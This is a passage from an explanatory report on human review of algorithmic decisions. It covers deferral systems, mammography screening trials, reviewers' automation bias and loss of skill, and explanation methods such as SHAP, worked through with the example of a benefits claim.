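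Learning to defer has the same weakness, because the router learned from files in which this pattern was rare or absent. When a case is unlike the training data, the confidence score is an extrapolation and can still be high. The EDPS recommends that systems check whether the conditions for doing the task reliably are met, and halt or change course if they are not. AI agents that are supposed to escalate difficult steps to a person also have to recognise that a step is difficult. More data may not help. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a setting in which human feedback comes only from deferred cases, so the system there would learn nothing about the 500 claims.

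Random sampling can reveal such a problem because it ignores the score. Reviewers would need about 27 hours, or 5 percent of their time, to also check 200 of the 6,100 cases that the model would settle alone. On average, the sample will contain 16 of the phantom jobs, about five of them wrongly decided, and someone is likely to notice five wrong stoppages with the same cause. The sample also gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If 4 of the 200 are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. Sampling does little for the individual claimant, because it catches only about 3 percent of the errors in these cases.

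Fixed mandatory categories give individuals more protection. The office can have the software send every claim with conflicting records to a person, whatever its score. Petrie's claim would then reach a reviewer even at 99 percent confidence. A mandatory category also suits irreversible decisions, which the cost rule treats like any other. But someone has to think of each category in advance, and each one uses up reviewers' time. If 1,200 claims a month have conflicting records, they take almost a third of the 3,900 places, and the threshold for all other cases has to fall again. Sampling and categories work well together, since the office can turn a cluster of errors found in the sample into a mandatory category the next month.

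### Reviewing only adverse decisions

Many review schemes, including the one in Petrie's office and Colorado's right to a review, cover only adverse decisions. This is reasonable because a person whose payments are wrongly stopped can lose her home, while the cost of a wrongly continued payment is spread over all taxpayers.

However, the office sees only some of the model's errors. By checking its 120 flagged claims, Petrie's office can learn that two-thirds of the flags are right, but not that 20 ineligible claimants are among the 880 claims that nobody opened. If it then retrains the model and treats unopened claims as correct, it trains the model to classify those 20 claimants as eligible.

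The hidden errors can hurt claimants too. The office may keep paying a claimant too little without the software recording an adverse decision. Unequal treatment is also hard to see, because if the model flags overlapping jobs in one district but not in another, each flag looks reasonable on its own. To find the difference, the office has to open some of the claims that passed. A random check of 100 of the 880 each month would find two or three of the missed cases, enough over a year to show what kind of claim the model misses.

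The hiring managers in the ICO's case study, by contrast, concentrated on high scorers, so they were likely to notice a weak candidate with a high score but not a strong one with a low score.

### Breast screening as a field test

Breast screening is a good setting for testing routing, because biopsies and later diagnoses show who had cancer. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority are normal.

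CoDoC, a deferral system from Google and DeepMind, was an early attempt to save some of this work. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an add-on to existing diagnostic models. It needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It uses these to estimate whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score. It typically accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends cases with scores in between to clinicians. Because few cases in the data are cancers, many cut-offs fit equally well, so the researchers smooth the estimates to avoid picking one by chance.

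In a test on the records of 25,856 women screened in England, CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25 percent and clinicians' workload by 66 percent compared with double reading, without missing more cancers. On tuberculosis X-rays, CoDoC did better than either the clinicians or the model alone with three of five commercial diagnostic models. With the other two, no method of deferring based on confidence scores could have helped significantly. Before buying a router, a deployer should therefore check whether its own model's scores contain the information needed to decide which cases a person should review.

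*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the work as theoretical because it used only historical data. The clinicians in those records had read a normal mix of images, and radiologists who received only the difficult ones might perform differently.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested routing on real patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software failed to score 368 examinations, which got standard double reading.

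MASAI was more cautious than CoDoC because a radiologist read every mammogram, and the score decided only whether a second radiologist read it too. The software's developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but 7.2 percent got a 10. The threshold therefore depended on the share of examinations to be read twice, as in an office with fixed staff, and not on how much harm an error would do.

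| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. They also rejected many of the software's warnings, even though other research shows that radiologists are prone to automation bias. They were instructed to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1 percent of examinations, unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women.

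The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that appear between one screening and the next. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 percent worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group.

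Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been larger by the next screening, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have done harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of such harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and that the lowest-grade early cancers did not increase.

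The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. The radiologists saw the risk scores, and for examinations scoring 8 or more they could display marks on suspicious areas after a first look. Routing explains the saved work, but the scores and marks may explain much of the extra detection. All the sites used one company's software and one make of mammography machine.

Norwegian data show a limit of routing cases by score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45 percent. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader with either version.

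Some researchers want to reduce human reading further. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. Sending radiologists only the examinations that the AI rated as high-risk could reduce human reading by about 70 percent, but would miss 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. They also discuss a French study in which AI re-reads mammograms that radiologists have classified as normal or benign. This adds work, but it checks for errors in cases that a review of adverse findings would leave out.

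England is starting a larger trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

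## Why do reviewers approve wrong outputs and overturn right ones?

The model flagged 120 claims in Joan Petrie's benefits office, 40 of them wrongly. The reviewer upheld 10 of the wrong flags and overturned 8 of the 80 correct ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

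The reviewer overrode 38 of the 120 flags, or 32 percent. If he had picked those 38 at random, he would have caught about 13 of the 40 false alarms and overturned about 25 of the 80 correct flags. Making him more sceptical or more trusting of all flags would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. To reduce both, he has to get better at telling correct flags from false alarms.

### Anchoring and automation bias

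Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first number or opinion one sees and adjust it too little. A reviewer who sees Petrie's score of 0.82 before opening her file may read the two overlapping jobs as confirmation of the score. Automation bias depends more on trust, because a reviewer checks less if he believes the software has already checked. A reviewer who distrusts the software can still anchor on its score.

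*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early experiment in which online participants predicted the risk that criminal defendants posed. Participants who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not tell how accurate either the score or their own predictions were. The scores also led them to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges, but the results cast doubt on the idea that people use a score only where it helps.

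Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. They gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. Without recommendations, participants favoured the white candidates for well-paid jobs about half the time. That share rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI system recommended only the white candidates, and fell to 9 percent when the system recommended only the Asian, Black or Hispanic candidates. With milder biases, modelled on those of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations.

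*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that only about one participant in ten resisted when the AI recommended every white candidate and nobody else. That bias is obvious, so the result conflicts with lead author Kyra Wilson's statement that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor also followed them to a large extent, which fits anchoring better than trust.

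The experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good, and participants could choose only three, so they had to favour one group. Following the recommendation broke the tie without requiring them to choose a worse candidate. The results apply best to close cases, which are also the cases a deferral system sends to people.

Some of this influence may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Diagnoses got worse by a similar amount in both groups.

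Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

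| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had a suggestion for every image they graded, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones and can't show how many errors the wrong ones added. Also, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate, though close to the one in three in Petrie's office.

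*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. They may have resisted the false marks because a mark on a scan is easy to check. Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when it points to something the reader can inspect, and that a conclusion is harder to check because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. In Petrie's case, "wages from two employers in April" is easier to check than 0.82.

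Reviewers can also miss a problem because the AI failed to flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking experiment led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 examinations without AI, and again with it six weeks later. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. Their rate of fixations on these images fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

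By contrast, readers did better with AI when it raised false alarms. They correctly cleared 39 percent of the normal examinations it had marked as suspicious, up from 21 percent without it. In one example, the AI's marks carried suspicion scores of only 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked the image as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A low score seems to reassure people whether or not it is right. An office that checks a random sample of the claims its model passed should therefore hide the scores from the reviewer, who may otherwise miss the same errors as the model.

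### When reviewers reject good advice

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment also under-relied on the system, choosing a different grade about a fifth of the time when the suggested one was right. One known cause is seeing a system make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm err were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. A reviewer who has just caught three flags for second jobs that didn't exist may therefore be too suspicious of the next flag, even if it is correct.

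People can also fail to benefit from good advice for less obvious reasons. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and they may also have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

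The largest experiment on reviewers and discrimination is a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). It had three stages:

- In Italy and Germany, 528 people played the part of applicants. They did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it through an investment and chose how much to pay back.
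- The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
- Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some saw grades from a fair model and some saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

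The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This made no difference to how much participants followed the grades. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers are "just as likely" to follow either kind of AI. However, the professionals often went against the grades. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the grades.

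The grades still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair model, this gap disappeared, and with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. A small influence on each decision can change how a whole group is treated without any reviewer feeling that they deferred to the machine. The generic model also increased discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

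Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithmic advice. They also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. The support for this second conclusion is weaker, because participants' stated preferences for gender and nationality influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. The model seems to have influenced choices separately, without changing how strongly participants acted on their preferences.

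These professionals may have followed the advice much less than the résumé readers did because they had their own grounds for a choice. Their applicants differed in age, education and income. They had also stated their preferences before seeing any applicants, and the researchers had shown them those preferences in a table, which may have strengthened them. The résumé readers had equally good candidates to choose from and four minutes. No experiment has varied these conditions separately, but the comparison suggests that people follow advice most when they have no strong view of their own.

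### Time, blame and the employer's goals

These experiments provide little evidence about time pressure, the most familiar explanation for poor review. The résumé readers all had four minutes, so their choices don't show whether having eight would have made a difference. Participants did show signs of inattention, picking the unqualified candidate in 15 percent of rounds even though the software never recommended him. The researchers excluded those rounds.

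Participants in the exam-grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues were short of time. Some gave up checking every answer and looked for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrated on borderline grades, where a point mattered most. Others picked the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A benefits reviewer with a quota could likewise work quickly through clear files and approve the plumber's irregular invoices without reading them.

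Fear of blame can push a reviewer towards either accepting or rejecting an output. Sánchez explains that a doctor who follows wrong advice may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects correct advice may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor. No experiment described here shows how much fear of blame affects doctors' decisions. In a benefits office, its effect probably depends on which mistakes managers notice. If a reviewer overrides a flag and a payment wrongly continues, an auditor can trace the mistake to him. A payment he wrongly stopped comes to light only if the claimant appeals, and he can then blame the software.

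A reviewer can also approve a wrong output because it suits his employer. The JRC researchers interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When its interests conflicted with their own sense of fairness, they put the employer first. These are only a few volunteers' statements, but they suggest a cause that closer attention would not remove. If the city rewards savings, a reviewer can read Petrie's file carefully, notice the doubt about her second job, and still stop the payment.

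### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to be able to do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The study compared procedures performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

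The patients in the two periods differed, and adjusting for these differences may not have fully removed their effect. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

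| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' rate was higher after AI than before it, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctors did the procedures. Among experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths.

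Pedersen and colleagues suggest timing as a possible explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. People who expect a prompt may search less carefully when there isn't one, and recover once they no longer expect it. If so, reviewers in a benefits office could perform worse on the day the software fails, even if they have not forgotten how to assess a claim. Neither study provides evidence about staff who have never worked without a model.

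### Judging before seeing the output

Hiding the score until reviewers have recorded their own decision is meant to prevent anchoring. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a first answer did not make the task take longer, but it seems to have led the radiologists to anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

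Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice about healthier meals. Participants had to decide first, request the advice, or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people disliked the most effective designs the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

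Such a remedy is worth using only if the errors it prevents cost more than the errors it adds. Suppose judging first lets Petrie's reviewer catch 4 more of the 40 false alarms but makes him overturn 8 more of the 80 correct flags, so that he makes 22 mistakes instead of 18. If a wrong stoppage costs 2,000 euros and a wrongly continued payment costs 500, the office still saves money overall, because it avoids 8,000 euros in losses and adds 4,000. If the two errors cost the same, the office loses money because the reviewer makes more mistakes.

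### Reasons and training

Having to justify the accuracy of their decisions can make people more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer errors from over-relying on an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Requiring reasons only for overrides favours acceptance, so an office could require them for acceptances too. Sánchez cites a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected AI advice, with reasons beyond the fact that a system gave it. At two minutes per written reason, the reviewer would spend four hours a month explaining all 120 decisions, compared with 76 minutes for his 38 overrides. Requiring reasons for every decision removes the incentive to accept, but no trial cited here tests whether reviewers would then catch more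 errors or just learn to write a standard sentence.

General training about AI is not enough to protect reviewers from wrong advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Those whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. The trial did not include physicians who hadn't taken the course, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done worse.

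Practice on actual failures has more support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with help from a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed wrong advice. A benefits reviewer could similarly practise on old claims with known outcomes, including phantom second jobs, and see the correct answer after each decision. The practice claims should also include plenty of correct flags, or he may learn to distrust them all. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of feedback and for guidance on when to override.

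In the résumé experiment, some participants first took a test of about five minutes that measured their unconscious associations between race and social status. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13 percent, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The test would be easy to add to training, but it would not justify ending checks for bias.

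Across 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis found that interventions helped in 7, made things worse in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. Twenty of the experiments used novices. Before requiring an intervention, an office should therefore test it on its own staff and count both the wrong outputs they approve and the right ones they overturn.

### Rotation and protected time

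Rotation could mean giving reviewers a break from monitoring or having them assess some claims without the model. Both are sensible responses to boredom and fading skills, but none of the experiments described here tested them as remedies. The Polish results are a reason for caution about unaided work, because those doctors were already alternating between procedures with and without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. If the fall was real, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A manager could still use unaided cases to measure how well staff perform without the model, though those cases would take longer to review.

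Protected time is a minimum time per case that managers cannot cut when the queue grows. The larger office from the routing example has four reviewers, who can handle 3,900 cases a month at eight minutes each. Allowing 12 minutes per case would take another 260 hours a month, or two more reviewers. If this raised the cost of a review from 30 to 45 euros, and a wrong decision costs 2,000 euros, the longer review would pay for itself once it cut the error rate by 0.75 percentage points. That is a modest target for staff who get 15 percent of cases wrong, but only if they spend the extra four minutes checking evidence such as payslips.

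## How do explanation tools show a reviewer what drove an output?

Extra time helps a reviewer only if he knows what to check. Joan Petrie's reviewer can't tell from her score of 0.82 that he should check the payslips or the date she left her old job. Explanation tools are meant to help by showing him what drove the score. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, but an unfaithful explanation can still look plausible.

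Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, distinguish models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, from "black box" models that need a separate technique to explain them afterwards. The main kinds of explanation would look something like this in Petrie's case, with invented figures:

| Kind | What it computes | What the reviewer sees | Question it answers |
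|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each input's share of the gap between this score and a comparison score of 0.12 | "Two employers +0.48, income +0.25, rent −0.03" | Which inputs pushed the score up or down? |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change in the inputs that would change the output | "With one employer in April and May, the score would be 0.31" | What would have to be different? |
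| Similar past cases | The stored cases with the closest inputs | Five earlier claims and how they ended | What happened in cases like this? |
| Calibrated confidence | How often past outputs with this score were right | "82 of 100 claims with this score were ineligible" | How often is a score like this right? |
| Reason codes | Stock phrases for the inputs with the largest attributions | "Wages from more than one employer" | What were the main reasons, in words? |
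| Scorecard | Nothing extra, because the model is itself a short sum of points | The list of points and the total | How did the model reach its total? |

### How the Shapley value divides a score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is among the attribution methods that British financial firms use most, according to a survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. It adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output and a baseline.

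Let d be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the score when the model knows only the inputs in a set S. The share of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in the score when i joins the set. The fraction is a weight. Together, the weights give the average change over every order in which the inputs could join.

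Suppose a fraud model uses two inputs. A customer scores 10 with neither a late payment nor a new address, 30 with only a late payment, 20 with only a new address, and 70 with both. With two inputs, each weight is ½, so a customer with both gets:

- Late payment: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 20) = 35
- New address: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 30) = 25

The shares add up to 60, the gap between 70 and the baseline of 10, but they don't show how the inputs work together. A late payment alone adds 20 points and a new address alone adds 10, so their separate effects would bring the score to only 40. The other 30 points come from the combination, and the Shapley rule splits them equally between the two inputs. A reviewer who sees bars of 35 and 25 can't tell that the customer would have scored 30 or less with only one of these facts.

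### Why the comparison group matters

To compute v(S), the tool has to fill in the inputs that the model supposedly does not know. It usually takes them from a comparison group, which in the example had neither a late payment nor a new address. Suppose the bank instead compares the customer with people who have all just moved house and paid on time. The baseline is now 20, and the score is 70 as soon as the model knows about the late payment:

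- Late payment: ½ × (70 − 20) + ½ × (70 − 20) = 50
- New address: ½ × (20 − 20) + ½ × (70 − 70) = 0

The two explanations differ even though the model and the case are the same, and both are correct. One explains why this customer scores higher than a settled customer who pays on time, and the other explains why she scores higher than other people who have just moved. A reviewer would be wrong to read the 0 for her address as proof that it made no difference, because she would have scored 30 with an old address.

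The explanation of Petrie's case could change in the same way. The tool would show a long bar for her two employers if it compared her with all claimants, but a shorter one if it compared her with claimants who changed jobs in spring, because many of them also have overlapping wage records. With the shorter bar, her reviewer would lose the clue he most needs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and cite a case in which switching the baseline from zeros to averages could reverse the sign of most attributions. They consider this a failure only when someone omits the baseline or presents the result as the only possible answer, since changing the baseline changes the question being answered. Their proposed ten-item checklist for researchers who report attributions includes the baseline. A review screen could state it in one line, such as "compared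 with 1,000 claimants from last year".

### Details of the other kinds

A counterfactual explanation also depends on which change the tool shows. If the bank investigates customers who score 50 or more, removing either the late payment or the new address alone would clear this customer, so the tool could show either change or both. With more inputs, the choice depends on how the tool measures the size of a change and which changes it excludes as implausible.

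Neither counterfactuals nor attributions describe causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that misread an attribution, such as +0.25 for income, as how much the prediction would change if the input rose by one unit.

Checking calibration requires records of how past cases turned out. Petrie's office flags only claims that score at least 0.70, so if the scores were calibrated, at least 70 percent of the flags should be right. Only 80 of the 120 flags were right, or 67 percent. That shortfall could be chance in a single month, but over a whole year it would suggest that the scores are too high.

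Reason codes matter most when the affected person also receives them. US rules require lenders who refuse credit to give specific reasons. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, points out that these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender derives the reasons from attributions, its choice of comparison group can determine which ones appear in the letter. If it compares the applicant with recent movers, the letter would mention the late payment but omit the new address, although the model used both.

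A scorecard avoids this problem because the reviewer has nothing to reconstruct. In the fraud example, a scorecard could start at 10 points and add 20 for a late payment, 10 for a new address and another 30 for having both. It would give the same four scores as the model, and the reviewer could see the 30 points for the combination. Few models can be reduced to four lines, though, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can understand only about seven rules at once.

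### Sibyl: explanations for child-welfare screeners

Even a simple kind of model can be hard to read when it has many inputs. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county was introducing a model that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and gives the result as a score from 1 to 20. The model has 461 inputs, although it is a type of linear regression, which textbooks often describe as readable.

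The researchers first had three teams review old cases with only the score. The teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own judgement, and one team said it wished it knew "how we got to the score". In interviews, the screeners asked why the model made its predictions, how much each factor mattered and what could change to reduce a child's risk. They could not use the model to answer the last question, because it had not learned causal relationships. Some screeners also wanted to see similar past cases, while others thought this would be too much to take in.

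The researchers then designed five views and tested four of them with 13 screeners, who analysed 73 cases in total. The case descriptions were real, but the model's inputs were synthetic.

| View | What it shows | Share of analyses in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | SHAP bars for the factors in this case | 91.8% |
| Factor Distributions | Typical factor values at a given score, and the share of children with that score who were removed from home | 20.5% |
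| Sandbox | The new score if the user changes up to four factors | 16.4% |
| Factor Importance | How much the model's accuracy depends on each factor overall | 0% |
| Similar Cases | Timelines of past cases with similar factor values | Not tested |

The screeners' routine may explain much of this result. A team spends five to ten minutes on a case, mostly weighing factors that raise the risk against factors that lower it, and the SHAP bars show the model's output in the same way. The screeners thought the general views had too much information for live decisions but could be useful in training. They also thought supervisors could use the Sandbox to review decisions afterwards. They objected to Similar Cases because their training discourages them from deciding a case by comparing it to another, so the researchers dropped it before the test.

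Small changes in presentation also mattered. Data scientists call a contribution "positive" when it raises the score, which can confuse screeners because a higher risk is bad news. Sibyl therefore labels the bars as risk factors and protective factors, and can list them side by side. It shows ten factors by default instead of more than 400, and replaces "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

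A long blue bar indicated that two missing parental birth dates were protective, which one screener could not believe. Zytek and colleagues conclude that models for such users need inputs that make sense to them. The bar may also have been a useful warning, since a gap in the records seemed to be lowering the predicted risk. Hiding such factors to avoid confusion would also have hidden a reason to doubt the score.

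The helpfulness figures are the screeners' own reports, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved. When screeners explained why they trusted a score, the most common reason was that it matched their intuition. Explanations may therefore be least persuasive when screeners disagree with the model.

Staff can also learn about a model outside live cases. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) found that screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had few chances to learn about the model they used. The researchers sketched two training screens but did not plan to build them for this model. On one, staff decide past cases with the model's help and get immediate feedback. On the other, they guess the model's score before seeing it. Practising these guesses could help a screener notice an odd score, but the researchers warn against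 assuming that workers should learn to act like the system.

### A fraud analyst's screen

In fraud review, explanations also have to be fast. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, built a screen that resembles professional tools and tested it with 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe three blocks:

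- The model's output is a score between 0 and 1, with its percentile and a plot of all scores, so the analyst can see whether 0.6 is unusual.
- The explanation is a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values, along with reason codes that software generates from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high".
- A data explorer shows the case's raw values next to the usual range for each input, which lets the analyst check the reasons but not alter the data.

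The analyst then chooses "risk" or "no risk" and rates their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The Shapley values for all the inputs add up to the gap between the score and the baseline, but a chart that shows only four of them usually leaves part of that gap unexplained. The fraud data in the study had 54 inputs, and the 50 not shown could together outweigh any bar on the screen. A fifth bar for "everything else" would show reviewers when this happens.

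Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible set of inputs. For 54 inputs that is 2⁵⁴ sets, or about 18 quadrillion, and a fraud system has to respond within milliseconds. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values without scoring every set. Other methods estimate the values from a sample of sets. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict each case's Shapley values in a single step. Where speed is less urgent, faster hardware may be enough. NVIDIA's *Explainable AI for credit risk management*, a case study by a company that sells such hardware, describes explaining entire loan portfolios in minutes instead of days.

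The neural network's accuracy depended on how the tool filled in missing inputs. The researchers tried eight methods and compared the network's results with those of a slower calculation. When the tool replaced missing inputs with zeros, the network picked the same top input as the slower calculation in 90 percent of cases on average. With counterfactual values, that fell to 53 percent, so nearly half of the analysts' explanations would have given a different main reason. The researchers describe the match as high across all versions, which is hard to accept for the counterfactual one.

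Participants found explanations clearest when the tool filled in each missing input independently, even though this can create unrealistic combinations. They found the version that filled in zeros confusing. None of the eight versions reliably improved their accuracy.

### When explanations conflict or mislead

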